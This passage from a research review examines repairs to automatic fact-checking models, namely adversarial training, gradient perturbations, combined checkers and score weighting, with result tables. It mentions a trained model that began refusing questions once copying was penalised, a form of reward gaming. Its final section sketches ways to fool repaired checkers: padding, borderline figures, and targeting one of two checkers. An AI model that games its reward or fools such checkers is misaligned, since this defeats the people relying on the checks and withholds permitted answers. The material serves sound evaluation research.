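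Phrases that vouch for the text seem the most likely of the inferred failures to emerge, since they raise several checkers' scores and language models already write similar ones. The experiments above don't report such phrases, but they didn't test for them specifically. Pham and colleagues' count of empty sentences could include these phrases without identifying them.

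## Repairs and how well they hold

The simplest way to repair a checker that misses a kind of edit is to train it on examples of that edit. This usually works for the kinds of edit included in the training. But the checker may still miss other kinds, and it may judge ordinary claims less accurately than before.

### Training on edited examples

In 2021, Chen and colleagues, who built AdvFact, retrained FactCC on half of its original data, and trained another version on the same half plus 34,912 examples made with AdvFact's four kinds of edit. On FaccTe's antonym claims, which are all false, the share caught rose from 8.96% to 80.45%.

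FactCC also accepted more of FaccTe's shortened claims, which all count as true (97%, up from 86%), so it did not get that result simply by rejecting more of everything. Its accuracy on the unedited claims fell from 88.27% to 88.07%, a difference of one claim in 503. That is weak evidence that ordinary accuracy held, because accepting every claim would score 87.67%. The copied sentences and human-written summaries are a better check, since their unedited versions all count as supported. The table shows percentages for four versions of FactCC.

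| Training data | Copied sentences accepted | Antonym versions caught | Human-written summaries accepted | Antonym versions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original data | 78.2 | 27.4 | 54.2 | 48.1 |
| Plus edited examples | 77.1 | 86.0 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
| Plus human-written summaries | 82.9 | 22.4 | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| Plus human-written summaries and edited versions of them | 81.9 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 82.7 |

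Before training on the edited examples, FactCC accepted 78% of the copied sentences and 73% of their falsified versions, so it could barely tell them apart. Afterwards it accepted 77% of the copied sentences and 14% of the falsified ones. The edited examples helped much less with rewording, since FactCC still rejected 42% of the human-written summaries. Training on such summaries made it accept more of them, but it then accepted most of the falsified ones too. It needed both kinds of example to do reasonably well at accepting the summaries and rejecting the falsified ones.

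The same software made the edits for training and testing, so these gains show that FactCC can learn AdvFact's edits, but not that it would catch other edits.

Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, separated the effect of edited examples from that of other improvements. They cleaned AlignScore's training data, cut it from 4.7 million examples to 452,000, and replaced the underlying language model with DeBERTa. For the final version, LIM-RA, they added about 40,000 examples with altered or rephrased names and numbers. These are the ROC AUC scores, in percent:

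| Checker | Altered names | Altered numbers | Average of three standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 64.3 | 86.4 | 83.2 |
| Cleaned data, new language model | 64.0 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| LIM-RA | 84.8 | 91.8 | 86.4 |

The edited examples account for the whole gain on names but only 0.4 points of the gain on the standard benchmarks. On SummEdits, whose edits are more varied and came from a different model, they added 0.2 points.

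The name edits are also peculiar, because a language model changed one or two letters, such as "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze", and the new claim counts as false. A checker trained on these edits may reject a true claim because of a typo. The number examples include harmless changes, which address a weakness in AlignScore. It gave 0.98 to a true claim about mountains "2,000 ft" high but 0.02 to the same claim with "2000 ft". LIM-RA gave them 0.94 and 0.86.

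Training on edited examples also helps with negations and hedges. Dhole and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on FEVER claims with and without AdvERSEM's edits. On their 200 hand-corrected test claims, its average accuracy across edit types was 76.3% before training, 78.4% after training on ordinary claims alone, and 85.0% after training that included edited claims. For edits with "hardly", training on ordinary claims alone lowered its score from 70% to 55%, while including edited claims raised it to 80%.

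The model's accuracy on about 80 ordinary FEVER claims stayed near 90% when Dhole and colleagues favoured the kinds of edit it had often got wrong, compared with 86% when they didn't. The difference is about three claims.

The training and test sets again used the same kinds of edits. On AVeriTeC, a set of real claims with evidence from websites, Dhole and colleagues found that training with edited examples raised measured accuracy on edited claims from 62.1% to 67.4%. But those claims had AdvERSEM's unreliable automatic labels, so closer agreement with the labels doesn't necessarily mean the model was more accurate. The training also rewards the model for accepting added attributions that the source may not contain.

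### Edits missing from the training data

In their 2026 study of number edits, Aarnes and Setty tested unfamiliar edits. After training on all six kinds of edit, Qwen3-8B caught 97.7% of the altered claims, up from 62.8%. It also accepted 93% of unedited true claims, up from 86%.

Even the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, caught 88.4% after this training, compared with 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro without it. But the Qwen3 model's lead came mainly from hidden figures and flipped signs, the two debatable edits. GPT-5.4 Pro was better at catching wrong ranges, wrong values after "about", and wrong values in changed notation.

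Aarnes and Setty then retrained Qwen3-8B six times, leaving out a different kind of edit each time. The table uses percentages to compare these models with the one trained on every kind. Three kinds of edit have no harmless version.

| Edit | False claims caught, all kinds in training | False claims caught, this kind left out | Harmless versions accepted, all kinds in training | Harmless versions accepted, this kind left out |
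|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About" | 95.7 | 97.8 | 89.2 | 54.0 |
| Range | 95.8 | 95.3 | 93.2 | 65.8 |
| Changed notation | 96.3 | 62.0 | 91.2 | 93.1 |
| Random figure | 99.5 | 94.0 | | |
| Flipped sign | 98.1 | 67.3 | | |
| Hidden figure | 100.0 | 13.4 | | |

Results on the harmless versions cast doubt on the model's apparent ability to handle "about" and ranges without training on them. It rejected almost half of the true claims containing "about", so it probably rejected many of the false ones because of the wording. Only random figures were clearly easy to catch without specific training, and they have no harmless version that could be used to check for the same problem.

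There is better evidence that the fully trained model compares quantities. It beat the untrained model by 7.5 points when the wrong figure was within 10% of the right one and by 8.4 points when it was 10% to 25% away, but by only 2.9 points when the figures differed by more than 100%. A model that only recognised odd-looking edits would have improved more on the larger, more conspicuous errors.

However, the model had learned to check whether two figures were roughly equal, which was too crude for VitaminC, where the number changes in the source instead of the claim. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for "more than $25 million". The fully trained model got 78.3% of the VitaminC verdicts right, compared with 91.0% for the untrained model. In 31.5% of pairs it accepted the claim when the source contradicted it, up from 8.4% before training. A prompt that described the mistake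 recovered only about half the loss.

Training on VitaminC instead raised accuracy on that dataset to 98.1%, but the model scored only 80.9% on the original and edited QuanTemp claims. Training on both datasets gave about 98% on each. Developers therefore need training examples with changed sources as well as changed claims, and including both did not lower accuracy in this experiment.

Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *FISCAL*, mostly edited sources. They started with financial documents and had a language model remove the evidence for a claim, change a value, credit a figure to the wrong year or company, or insert a conflicting detail. Other edits shortened the source or paraphrased the claim without changing the label. The researchers then trained the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck on 14,304 examples.

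On their own test set, its F1 rose from 67.3% to 86.4%. On two outside financial datasets, F1 rose from 59.7% to 70.5% (FinDVer) and from 53.1% to 60.7% (Fin-Fact). Their precision and accuracy figures also imply how many unsupported claims the checker caught:

| Test | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| FISCAL's own data | 58.2% → 85.0% | 85.2% → 88.3% |
| FinDVer | 45.6% → 58.4% | 92.8% → 92.8% |

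Most of the improvement came from fewer false rejections, and on FinDVer all of it did. The paraphrased claims in the training data seem to have been responsible. Without them, the checker accepted only 53.0% of supported claims on FISCAL's own data, fewer than before training. Leaving out the changed values made almost no difference.

Sharma and colleagues kept an example only if two language models confirmed its label, which may have removed hard cases from both the training and test data. They tested only financial claims, so the results don't show whether MiniCheck still works as well on news or meeting transcripts.

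### Training examples made from gradients

Rules can only produce the errors their developers thought of. In 2021, Zeng, Chen and colleagues, in *Gradient-based Adversarial Factual Consistency Evaluation for Abstractive Summarization*, used the model's own weaknesses to make harder examples. They began with rule-made ones, in which software had swapped names or pronouns or negated a verb. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and Zeng and colleagues altered these numbers instead of the words. If $e$ stands for the embeddings of an example, $Y$ for its label and $L$ for the model's loss (how wrong its verdict is), the change is

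$$v = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_{e} L(e, Y)$$

The gradient $g$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and $\varepsilon$ keeps the step small. The model trains on both $e$ and $e + v$, with the same label. For false summaries, the embeddings of the wrong words stay unchanged so the model stays sensitive to those words.

Unlike a rule-made edit, the perturbed input doesn't correspond to any sentence, so nobody can read it to check the label. The method assumes that such a small change preserves the meaning. It adapts to the model at every step of training, but it trains the model to keep its verdict steady under small disturbances and can't supply a kind of factual error that the original rules left out.

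Balanced accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.5% to 73.3% on human-labelled summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, and from 56.7% to 57.2% on BBC summaries. The first set has only 62 unsupported claims, so catching one more would account for the whole gain. The checker also accepted slightly more human-written summaries, so ordinary accuracy did not drop. Zeng and colleagues didn't run a stress test. The mistakes they print from the CNN and Daily Mail set involve claims that copy most of their words from the source and get a very small part wrong, as in many stress tests.

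### Combining checkers

Combining checkers can help if they make different mistakes, but the rule for combining them determines which mistakes remain. Suppose two checkers each accept 90% of supported claims and catch 67% of unsupported ones, and their mistakes are independent. If a claim passes only when both checkers accept it, the pair catches about 89% of unsupported claims but accepts only 81% of supported ones. If one checker's acceptance is enough, the pair accepts 99% of supported claims but catches only about 45% of unsupported ones.

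| Rule | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Use one checker | 90% | 67% |
| Reject if either checker rejects | 81% | 89% |
| Reject only if both reject | 99% | 45% |

Real checkers share many mistakes, so the differences would be smaller, but the trade remains.

Hobbs and Hinson chose a version of the cautious rule for GauntletScore, in which a contradiction counts only if two readers agree on it. The third and most expensive reader, Reader C, sees every claim except those that Readers A and B both find supported with high confidence. Readers A and B settled 5,911 of the 29,320 test claims this way and were right on 98.7% of them. Compared with Reader C alone on a sample of claims, GauntletScore kept 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson defend the choice by arguing that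 false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker.

Hobbs and Hinson also added a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It caught 29 unsupported claims and rejected 107 supported ones. Supported claims are much more common in the benchmark, so each figure is slightly under half a percent of its group. The benefit and the harm therefore nearly cancel in balanced accuracy over all claims together, though the rule raised almost four false alarms for every error it caught. They had adopted the rule because it helped on development data, and they kept it because they could no longer test a change on the same benchmark. They didn't test GauntletScore on deliberately edited claims.

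Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, did test a combination on such edits. They rescaled an NLI score $N$ and a conventional text-quality score $M$, usually a measure of similarity, to run from 0 to 1, then took a weighted average:

$$C = w\,N + (1 - w)\,M$$

The test requires a metric to prefer a correct paraphrase of the original to a near-copy with one error. This is harder than comparing a sentence with its own altered version, because the wrong answer shares more words with the original. When the metrics compared summaries with a human-written one, ROUGE was correct only 18.5% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. BERTScore scored 59.8% and the better of two NLI models 86.4%. When they compared summaries with the source article, the same NLI model scored 72.0% and a version of BARTScore 42.7%.

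For summaries, combining the NLI score with a conventional metric worked best when the NLI score had a weight of 0.8. This improved the conventional metrics by about 25% to 30% on both the edited texts and standard benchmarks. Chen and Eger chose the weight using the same results, so these gains may be somewhat overstated. With so much weight on the NLI score, the combination comes close to replacing the conventional metric.

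The evidence that mixing itself helps is clearer in machine translation, where the NLI models did well on the edits but poorly on standard benchmarks. Adding them to the conventional metrics at a weight of only 0.2 to 0.3 improved those metrics by 14% to 16% on the edits and 5% to 6% on the benchmarks. The NLI models were weak on typing errors and scrambled word order, which the other metrics often caught.

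### Changing how scores add up

Splitting a text into single claims makes a wrong detail easier to find. On AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore got 15 claims right that Reader A got wrong, and eight of those depended on reading a multi-sentence summary one sentence at a time.

Splitting texts into sentences helps only if the final score still reflects errors found in individual sentences. Chen and Eger compared an NLI model that read whole texts with the untrained version of SummaC, which uses the same model. On edited summaries, the whole-text version chose the correct summary over a near-copy containing an error 72% of the time, and SummaC did so 53% of the time. SummaC's averaging may explain the difference, since the error affects one sentence of the near-copy while rewording can lower the score of every sentence in the correct summary. The two versions also used the NLI model's probabilities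 differently, which may explain part of the gap.

Scoring a text by its worst part avoids the averaging problem but causes many more false rejections. GauntletScore similarly accepts a claim only if all its parts hold. The table compares it with Reader A, which judges the whole claim at once.

| Dataset | Supported claims kept, Reader A → GauntletScore | Unsupported claims caught, Reader A → GauntletScore |
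|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 97.4% → 95.0% | 36.8% → 57.9% |
| RAGTruth | 92.7% → 84.9% | 78.9% → 90.8% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 76.5% → 64.9% | 75.1% → 85.0% |
| WiCE | 88.3% → 71.2% | 83.4% → 92.7% |

GauntletScore also has more readers, so the all-parts rule isn't the only cause of these differences. On AggreFact-CNN, where a typical error is one wrong detail in a long, otherwise accurate summary, the stricter method does little harm. On WiCE, which checks Wikipedia sentences against the pages they cite, it does more harm than good. AI agents that read 30 of the WiCE errors found that GauntletScore had mostly rejected fair paraphrases, or claims with a trivial detail missing from the source.

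These results are for ordinary claims. Neither Hobbs and Hinson nor Chen and Eger tested a worst-part rule on padded or deliberately edited text, so using the rule for stress tests is still a proposal supported by arithmetic.

Importance weighting is a compromise between the average and the worst part. If $s_j$ is the score of claim $j$ and $w_j$ its importance, the text's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

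Suppose an answer contains four true minor claims that score 0.95 each and a false main claim that scores 0.05. The plain average is 0.77. If the main claim has a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 1, the score falls to 0.50. But adding ten copied sentences that score 0.99 each would bring it back to 0.77, unless they had a weight below 1. Graded weights therefore increase the amount of padding needed to hide a false claim, but don't prevent padding from working. None of the experiments above tested graded weights.

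Wanner and colleagues designed a rule that flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported. Padding the answer can't prevent the flag, but the rule does not flag errors in minor details.

### Attackers who know the repair

Almost all of these tests used edits that were not designed with the repair in mind. An attacker who knew about the repair would write false claims unlike the repaired checker's training examples and keep the ones it accepted. A fair test would give the attacker the same number of attempts against the original and repaired checkers, then have people confirm that the accepted claims were false.

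Some likely attacks follow from how the repairs work. An attacker could target the Qwen3 model trained only on edited claims by setting a limit just beyond the source's figure, as in the "$25 million" example. LIM-RA still averages over sentences, so copied text should still raise its score. If a rule rejects a claim only when both checkers do, an attacker needs to fool only one. A claim that fools GauntletScore's first two readers with high confidence never reaches the third. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that their training may not protect against manipulation spread over several sentences or broader rhetorical tricks.

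The filters that Jiang, Qazi and their colleagues built against padding and planted evidence were also tested only on attacks designed without the filters in mind. Reinforcement learning comes closer to testing against attacks that adapt, because the model being trained adjusts to changes in the reward. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying, for example, their model started refusing questions instead.
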